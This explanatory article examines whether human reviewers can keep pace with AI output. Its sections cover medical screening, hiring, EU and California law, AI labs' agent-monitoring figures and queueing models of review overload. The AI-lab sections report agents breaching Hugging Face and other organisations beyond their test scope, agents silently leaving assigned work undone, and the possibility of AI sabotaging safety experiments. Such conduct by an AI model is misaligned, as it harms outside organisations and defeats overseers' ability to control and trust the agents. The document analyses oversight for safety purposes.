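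The strongest recent field evidence comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group of the randomised MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest scores. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The rate of false alarms was nearly the same.

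The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These include some of the cancers that both humans and AI had missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer readings led to more missed cancers.

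Human effort per case fell by almost half without any visible loss, which is direct evidence against treating a falling review ratio as a sign of failure. But the conditions were favourable. At least one radiologist still read every image, and the AI had a narrow task on which researchers had already tested it. Cancers that everyone missed also tended to be discovered later, whereas a wrongly rejected benefit claim or job application may never be.

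An experiment on hiring had a much worse result. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Some versions of the AI favoured candidates of a particular race over equally qualified candidates. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the AI was biased, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, and some did so even when they thought the advice was poor.

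This is close to a planted-error test, since the researchers knew the advice was biased. The 90% figure is for the most severe bias, and nobody's job depended on the choices, so it isn't an estimate of how recruiters behave. Automation bias may be part of the explanation. But when two candidates are equally good, the reviewer loses nothing by following the AI, and each choice looks defensible. The bias shows up only across many decisions, so someone who approves one shortlist at a time can't easily see it.

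### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then the person can usually demand that a human look at the case.

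The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could add a person who approves everything. European data-protection authorities tried to close it in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

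In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to dismissals by Uber, which had cut off several drivers after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their part in the decisions little more than symbolic and ruled against the company.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks buying its scores made the decisions and that it made none. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. In the case before the court, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A record of almost always following the machine can therefore count against a company, even if a person signs each decision.

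Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lawmakers have postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

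California has passed separate rules for insurance and for employment. The insurance rules, in the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), became law on September 28, 2024. According to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024), a licensed physician must review any denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity. The text of the bill, in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), also allows review by other licensed professionals who are competent in the clinical issues. AI may assist, but a qualified professional must make the decision, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

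The same sentence about who may deny care was already in California law, and the patients suing Cigna rely on it. Cigna's reviewers were doctors, so requiring a qualified person did not by itself guarantee a real check. A newer law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

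California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

From July 1, 2027, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the result, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People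 Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide written before the law was signed, lists evidence a reviewer might use, such as personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and witness interviews.

Of all these rules, SB 947 comes closest to specifying what a reviewer must do. A reviewer who has to find support in the underlying data or other evidence can't do the job in 1.2 seconds. But the word "corroborate" may encourage reviewers to look for evidence that supports the machine and stop when they find some. The duty also depends on what "primarily" means, and an employer could claim that the software was only one factor. A violation may bring a civil penalty of $500, which could be less than the cost of a thorough investigation, although the state can also order the employer to give the worker the job back.

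None of these rules sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum caseload for each reviewer. Article 14 comes closest. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it sets no minimum time for their checks. The California judge's comment about 1.2 seconds suggests that courts may treat some review times as too short to count, but it came in an early ruling, and the judge didn't say how long would be enough.

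Lawmakers can set such limits. In the United States, federal rules bar technicians who screen cervical smears under a microscope from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Technicians must spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes for each. Supervisors set lower limits for individual technicians according to their performance. A limit is easier to choose for slides, which are much alike, than for dismissals or insurance claims, which may take anywhere from a minute to a week to check. Regulators could still require each organisation to measure how long a proper check of its own cases takes, and to limit its reviewers' caseloads accordingly.

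## Can AI developers still review the work their own systems do?

AI companies use their current models to build the next ones, so a mistake that gets past their reviewers can end up in a model. Suppose an agent writes the code that filters training data, and reviewers miss a fault in it. When someone later finds the fault, the company can revert the code in minutes. But if the company has already trained a model on the badly filtered data, it has to train the model again. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such flaws are costly to repair and may be undetectable in the finished model.

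Faults in the tools that test models could be worse, because the company relies on those tools to decide whether a model is safe to use. A model that passes a faulty test may go on to write the next set of tests. Anthropic says in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions could compound as models build their successors. Models might also cause such faults deliberately. The blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility of AI systems sabotaging safety experiments or poisoning the training of future models.

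In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists pull-request reviews among the "blocking interventions" it relies on, along with measures such as isolating agents from other systems.

### How much code Anthropic has to check

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses this figure, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses a higher one. Both figures come from Anthropic. The lower one counts lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. The higher one is its leaders' estimate and includes scripts and experimental code. That extra code matters for research because an experiment can run on a script that never goes through a pull request.

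The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But for reviewers, the number of lines matters more than productivity. If Anthropic's engineers review one another's code and spend as long on it as before, they have an eighth of the time for each line. At the company He and colleagues studied, code per developer rose about 2.4 times.

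Anthropic says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. In a hypothetical example, a change takes an engineer eight hours to write and a colleague two hours to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, so the team works 3.3 times as fast and spends two thirds of its time on review. To reach eight times its original speed, the team would have to finish each change in 75 minutes, which would leave only 15 minutes for review.

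Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so review can't have been a fixed limit on their output either. They may have spent more hours on review, read faster, or left more of it to machines. The essay gives no figures for review hours or coverage, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. That is useful, because those bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. But the test doesn't measure how many bugs human reviewers catch that the automated reviewer would miss. The bugs also came from a public service, where failures tend to get noticed, whereas a fault that slightly distorts an experiment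 may never cause an incident.

Anthropic also reports that staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. By May, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. Claude has plainly become more capable, but some of the measured improvement could come from staff checking less, because users who stop looking for mistakes also stop correcting them.

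### Thirty thousand agents, fifty cases a week

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and it means that AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the result.

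Anthropic based the figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company checks them in two ways. An automated monitor examines every action before it runs. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people.

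Humans therefore see about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On those figures, people look at about one in every one to two million transcripts. This total is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of a billion decisions a month, which would mean only two to five decisions per transcript. The second system may cover more than the research agents, or it may count short fragments of work as transcripts.

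A review ratio from these figures would be close to zero, but Pistillo and colleagues' objection to counting raw text applies here too. Nobody needs to read millions of routine transcripts if the monitors sort them well, and staff also see the agents' work in other ways, such as when they approve results. It matters more how many serious cases the monitors fail to include in the 50. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a section on testing the second system. People could check directly for missed cases by reading a random sample of the transcripts that system did not flag.

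It would also help to know whether 50 is the number of cases that deserve human attention, which should rise as the number of agents grows, or the number the staff can handle, which will stay at 50.

Anthropic has disclosed that Claude agents refused parts of a task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. The incident was small and the news item is weak evidence, but work that an agent silently leaves undone is easy to miss because there is no suspicious action for a monitor to block.

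### OpenAI's figures and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its own account of AI in its research in September 2026. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). So people were paying enough attention to step in on longer tasks. But as with Anthropic's correction rate, that share could fall either because the agents improve or because people pay less attention. Bodkin and colleagues add that people may intervene because they have read the code and found a fault, or only because the output looked wrong.

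The Hugging Face incident is one of the few cases that show how long detection can take. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, investigated afterwards and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

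Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not find out until July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A person reading one message or file per minute would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, to read all 70,000. No team could have read them all as they appeared. But the volume doesn't fully explain the delay, because a reviewer who sampled a few dozen messages might have seen that something was wrong. The delay depended on whether a person or machine was checking the right part of the output and could determine how to respond. The published dates don't show how much time OpenAI lost at each stage of Pistillo and colleagues' recovery-time measure.

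This was an extreme case, and the agents' task was hacking, so we can't infer from it how long OpenAI takes to notice ordinary mistakes. Anthropic has had this problem too. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

### What outsiders have checked

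The companies themselves supplied all the figures above on code, agents, monitoring and interventions, except for METR's count of agents and messages in the Hugging Face incident. METR has also examined some of what Anthropic reports about its research, with mixed results.

METR's first review covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* allowed for corrections METR expected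 Anthropic to make, and no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence.

In the second, deeper check, a small METR team spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

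The assessment also shows how unreliable self-reports can be. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Staff reports of how carefully they review AI work call for the same caution.

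METR studied the speed of research, so its findings don't confirm Anthropic's figures on monitoring or show whether Anthropic's staff catch mistakes. But Rodriguez observes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster cycle leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps build the next one.

METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in this. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that review has become a bottleneck. Both could be true if Anthropic eases the bottleneck by changing how it reviews work or by reviewing less of it. Outsiders can't investigate this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

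Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's.

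Even so, METR's access revealed details that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

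### Fewer comments per line in open AI projects

Outsiders can study review directly where AI developers publish their code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed GitHub pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and the true share was probably higher because many developers leave no trace of using it.

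The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Even so, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed stayed at around 80% for those without detected AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, so a few contributors with many pull requests evidently accounted for it.

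Human reviews seem to have become less thorough. Among pull requests that people reviewed, human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% where there were none. Multiplying these rates by the growth in code suggests that each contributor's work received about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates, but it matches what He and colleagues found at one company.

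Fewer comments per line don't prove that people read less carefully. AI-written code may need fewer corrections, automated reviewers may have caught the obvious faults first, or many of the extra lines may be tests. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems fair.

Human review coverage did fall for the accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. These 42 accounts use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of those pull requests in early 2024, but fewer than 30% at the lowest point since then. In projects that were active throughout the period, the share fell less, to about 40%. These accounts may be the closest public equivalent to a company running thousands of agents. But the researchers selected them by volume, so some may be submitting routine updates without any AI.

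### Testing whether staff understand the work

Some AI researchers say they now read little of the code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June essay described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. We don't know how typical these individual remarks are.

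Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on automation and oversight, but neither has proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic does have a threshold for speed, which it reaches when AI doubles the pace at which models improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. But a speed threshold doesn't measure how well staff understand the work, which could be good or poor at any speed.

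Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing directly whether teams understand their own work. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the team, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

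For each important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one person must show a thorough understanding. The standard for interpreting results is lower, and nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

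Because the audits rely on sampling, their cost doesn't have to grow with AI output. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 when a quarter of projects would fail. Finding one failure also gives little information about how common failures are, so Bodkin and colleagues want a failure to lead to closer scrutiny.

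The threat of an audit may by itself make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Audits could also be hard to fake, since a team that can't explain its own work would have little time to study it.

Even a team that understands its work thoroughly can overlook a fault, so audits would supplement review, not replace it. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it, and competition could push companies to weaken the standard. Some researchers might argue that human understanding becomes unnecessary as AI reviewers improve. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that AI review is adequate on its own.

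Nobody has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, in which a failed audit would not stop any work. They estimate the pilot would take company staff about 150 hours and the auditors about 1,000 (roughly 45 per audit). The auditors would need to be as expert as the people they question, and few people outside the AI companies are.

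## What happens when the demand for checking nears the reviewers' limit?

Naito's condition for careful review is that reviewers have at least as much time as their work needs. A team can meet this condition and still develop backlogs, because work doesn't arrive evenly and some items take much longer to check than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how delays grow with utilisation, the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which reviewers can handle it. Utilisation is the inverse of Naito's ratio, so a team with a ratio of 1.05 has a utilisation of about 95%.

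### A team that can check ten items a day

Suppose a team can check ten items a day on average. Write μ for this capacity and λ for the number of items that arrive each day. A new item finds, on average, N others either waiting or under review. The team has to finish those and then the new one, taking 1/μ days over each, so the mean time an item spends in the system is:

T = (N + 1)/μ

By Little's law, N also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each item stays, or λT. For example, if eight items arrive each day and each stays for half a day, there will be four in the system on average. Putting λT in place of N and solving for T gives:

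T = 1/(μ − λ)

Recovery slows down faster than turnaround does. After a disturbance, such as a holiday or a sudden batch of work, the queue takes time to return to its usual pattern. Gamarnik and Goldberg (2013), in *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue*, give the classic result for how long:

recovery time = 1/(√μ − √λ)²

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Recovery time | Time to clear 100 extra items |
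|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 9 days | 50 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 38 days | 100 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 156 days | 200 days |

The recovery time describes only the last stage, when the queue is already close to normal. In that stage, the remaining disturbance shrinks by nearly two thirds over each recovery time. A large backlog has to drain first, and the last column shows how long that takes on average, which is the size of the backlog divided by the spare capacity, μ − λ.

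Each row has half the spare capacity of the row above, which doubles the turnaround but roughly quadruples the recovery time. A manager might accept a two-day turnaround without realising that the effects of one bad week could now last for months.

The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- Items arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
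- The team works like a single reviewer who handles one item at a time.
- Nothing leaves the queue without a review, and the queue can grow without limit.
- Reviewers work at the same speed however long the queue gets.

Real teams don't meet any of these assumptions. For example, agents that work overnight deliver their output in a batch each morning, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts.

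The recovery formula treats the team as one reviewer, but Gamarnik and Goldberg cite a proof that it also holds for several reviewers once utilisation is high enough, with μ as their combined capacity. For five reviewers who each check two items a day, 64% utilisation is always high enough, so the recovery times in the table would be the same. Items would spend somewhat longer in the system, since each reviewer works more slowly than the whole team.

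Many companies also check work in stages, such as an automated test, then an AI review, then a human review. *Series Jackson networks and non-crossing probabilities* (2008) shows that when queues follow one another, the stage with the least capacity determines how long the whole line takes to recover. If that stage is human review, faster machine checks won't speed up the recovery.

The assumption that nothing leaves the queue without a review is more important. Suppose eleven items arrive each day at a team that can check ten. The queue stops growing only if people abandon one item a day, for example because authors lose interest. If each waiting item has a 1% chance of being abandoned on any day, the queue will level off at about 100 items and take about 100 days to get most of the way there. If the chance is 0.1%, both figures rise to about 1,000. *Spectral gap of the Erlang A model in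 the Halfin-Whitt regime* (van Leeuwaarden and Knessl, 2013) proves that overloaded queues with few abandonments settle extremely slowly. A project with thousands of open pull requests may therefore still be far from its eventual backlog.

### Critical slowing down

Slow recovery is also a general warning sign in systems that can tip from one condition into another. As such a system nears its tipping point, it usually takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. For example, a lake that is close to turning murky may take weeks to clear after a storm when it used to take days.

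Researchers can often detect critical slowing down without disturbing the system themselves, because small random disturbances happen all the time. If a system receives a random nudge each day and loses half of any deviation from normal, the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's is 0.5. If it loses only a tenth, the correlation is 0.9, and the variance, which measures how widely the system swings, is about four times as large. The usual indicators are therefore rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own recent past).

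Both indicators rise in the review queue as arrivals near the reviewers' limit. The standard deviation of the number of items in the system is about 4.5 at 8 arrivals a day, 9.5 at 9 arrivals and 19.5 at 9.5 arrivals. At those same rates, the correlation between the queue's length on one day and the next is at least 0.67, 0.90 and 0.97. A company could calculate both indicators from the timestamps its software already records.

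However, a simple queue doesn't have a tipping point in the way a lake does. Once arrivals fall, a review team will clear its backlog and work as well as before, whereas a murky lake may stay murky even after farmers use less phosphorus. The indicators can show that a team is running out of capacity, but not that it is about to stop catching errors.

The warnings may also come too late. At 95% utilisation, a year contains little more than two recovery times, so even a year of daily records gives only a rough estimate of the variance, and few teams have that long. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests tripled in a little over twelve months. At that pace, a team's arrivals would rise from 8 to 9.5 a day in about two months. Swings in the queue can also grow because agents start to deliver work in bigger batches, which would look like a warning even if the team had plenty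 of capacity.

### How the warning can disappear

People rarely keep working at the same speed while a queue grows. Suppose the team with 9.5 arrivals a day halves the time it spends on each item, which doubles its capacity to 20 a day. Suppose also that, as in the earlier invented example of missed errors, 5% of items contain an error and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%.

| At 9.5 arrivals per day | Full check | Half the time per item |
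|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 95% | 48% |
| Mean time in the system | 2 days | a tenth of a day |
| Recovery time | 156 days | half a day |
| Standard deviation of items in the system | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Correlation from one day to the next | at least 0.97 | at most 0.15 |
| Time to clear 100 extra items | 200 days | 10 days |
| Errors missed per 1,000 items | 10 | 30 |

The team misses three times as many errors, even though every measure of the queue improves. Someone looking for critical slowing down would wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

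Even a 13% cut in the time spent on each review would be enough to hide the problem, because it would bring the mean turnaround at 9.5 arrivals back to half a day, the same as at 8 arrivals. Few reviewers would notice the change, and a company that sets turnaround targets encourages it. At the company He and colleagues studied, silent approvals rose and waiting times then fell, which is consistent with faster reviews, although nobody recorded how long those reviews took.

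Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem they call oversight saturation. When agents act faster than people can review, automation bias and repeated requests wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex. Reviewers may eventually disengage or lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues warn that all this can happen long before any particular failure gets through.

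They suggest tracking the age of the approval queue together with approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each item, how often they escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they catch. The combination is useful because skimming lowers the queue's age but also raises approvals per hour and shortens the time per item. Efficient reviewers can produce the same pattern, so planted errors are essential for telling them apart from careless ones.

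Reid and colleagues also suggest testing overseers on past cases. Reviewers first judge the cases with as much time and help as they need, to establish the right answers. The company then checks how many of the same problems its overseers catch under their normal load. The difference gives an idea of which known types of failure the overseers miss. Reid and colleagues offer all of this as guidance for managers and don't estimate the load at which saturation begins.

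### A simulated reviewer who tires

So far the reviewers have chosen to work faster, but they might also get worse at reviewing without meaning to. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Emre Turan, simulates this decline in a person who approves an AI agent's actions.

Turan labeled 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. He marked 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 to be blocked, and counted the 83 in the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model together gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score went ahead automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

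In the main version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability on the nth review is:

1 − 0.02 × (n − 25), but never less than 0.2

By the 50th review, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions, and from the 65th onwards only a fifth. A dangerous action can get through because the scoring system never sends it to the reviewer or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

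| Reviews before tiring starts | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions and lets about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through. Sending the reviewer every action lets about 47 through.

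Turan says this result follows from the fatigue he assumed and isn't a finding about people. If reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, sending every action for review would always catch the most, since a reviewer can't catch an action they never see. The result depends on reliability falling steeply, at a rate Turan chose. The formula also has no term for rest, so in the model a reviewer who takes a break after 60 reviews comes back just as tired.

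Turan's assumption that reviewers tire is broadly realistic, but the details may be far off. Turan's reviewer is perfect when fresh, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which leaves less room for fatigue to lower their detection rate.

What counts as dangerous is also debatable. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same actions in each role. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Different labels would change the percentages, and perhaps also the best share of actions to send for review.

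The order of review matters too. In the simulation, extra actions do harm because they come before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. A team that reviews finished work in batches could check the riskiest items first, so adding low-risk items at the end wouldn't affect the earlier checks. This is much harder with permission prompts, because the agent usually has to wait for each answer before it can continue.

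### When a backlog slows the work itself

Turan's reviewer gets less accurate but never slower. If a growing backlog also slows people down, a queue can have a tipping point. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models how this could happen in organisations that face a stream of small, familiar interruptions.

One of the cases behind it is the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Both aircraft had been diverted there after a bomb attack at another airport. One crew faced limits on their working hours, drifting cloud, narrow runways and garbled radio messages. An experienced crew could handle any one of these, but together they absorbed the crew's attention, and the captain began to take off without clearance.

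In the model, unresolved interruptions pile up. Stress depends on how fast people would have to work to clear them in the time available, compared with their normal pace. Moderate stress makes people work faster, but high stress makes them slower and more prone to mistakes. A growing pile therefore corrects itself up to a certain point, because people speed up, but beyond that point it slows them down and so grows further.

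Rudolph and Repenning tested the model with sudden surges. When they doubled the number of new interruptions for one minute, the simulated organisation worked faster and returned to normal. When they raised it by 120% for one minute, performance collapsed and did not recover, even after arrivals went back to their old rate. The simple review queue would have cleared both surges.

Uneven arrivals can have the same effect as a surge. In two simulations averaging ten interruptions a minute, the organisation coped when the standard deviation was one but collapsed after about an hour when it was two. Even with the steadiest arrivals simulated, a chance run of interruptions eventually caused a collapse, after anything from 78 to 15,000 minutes. The margin for such runs shrinks as utilisation rises, and when people are already working at their maximum rate, the slightest extra load is enough to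 cause a collapse.

Rudolph and Repenning suggest a possible early warning of overload. As the backlog rises, people at first complete more work per minute, but then their rate starts to fall while the backlog is still rising. They also think people shouldn't stop to rethink their approach during an overload, because that takes time they don't have. As a better response, they give the example of the turnaround time on Everest, which climbers agree on before they set out and then follow without discussion. The maximum load per reviewer that Reid and colleagues recommend could work the same way if the company decides in advance which agents it will pause.

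The model doesn't fit most AI review very well, though. It assumes that people can't ignore an interruption, and that if they handle one wrongly, the mistake shows up at once and the interruption stays in the pile. But a reviewer who wrongly approves a pull request has one less item to deal with, and the mistake may not show up for months. Overload then causes missed errors instead of a collapse, and there is no early warning because the rate of completed work never falls. The model better fits curl's security team, which had to deal properly with every report and eventually stopped accepting them for a month.

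The model also assumes that performance rises and then falls with stress. That idea goes back to experiments that gave electric shocks to mice, and critics question how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for problems that people must solve within minutes or a few hours, which could cover a burst of permission prompts but not a backlog that lasts for weeks. They built the model from case studies and earlier research, so it explains how a tipping point could arise but does not test whether real organisations have one.

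### Deaths on crowded hospital wards

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, looked for a threshold in data about real people. They used records from 2004 and 2005 on 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia. For each day of a patient's first week, they estimated how the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far affected the risk of dying that day.

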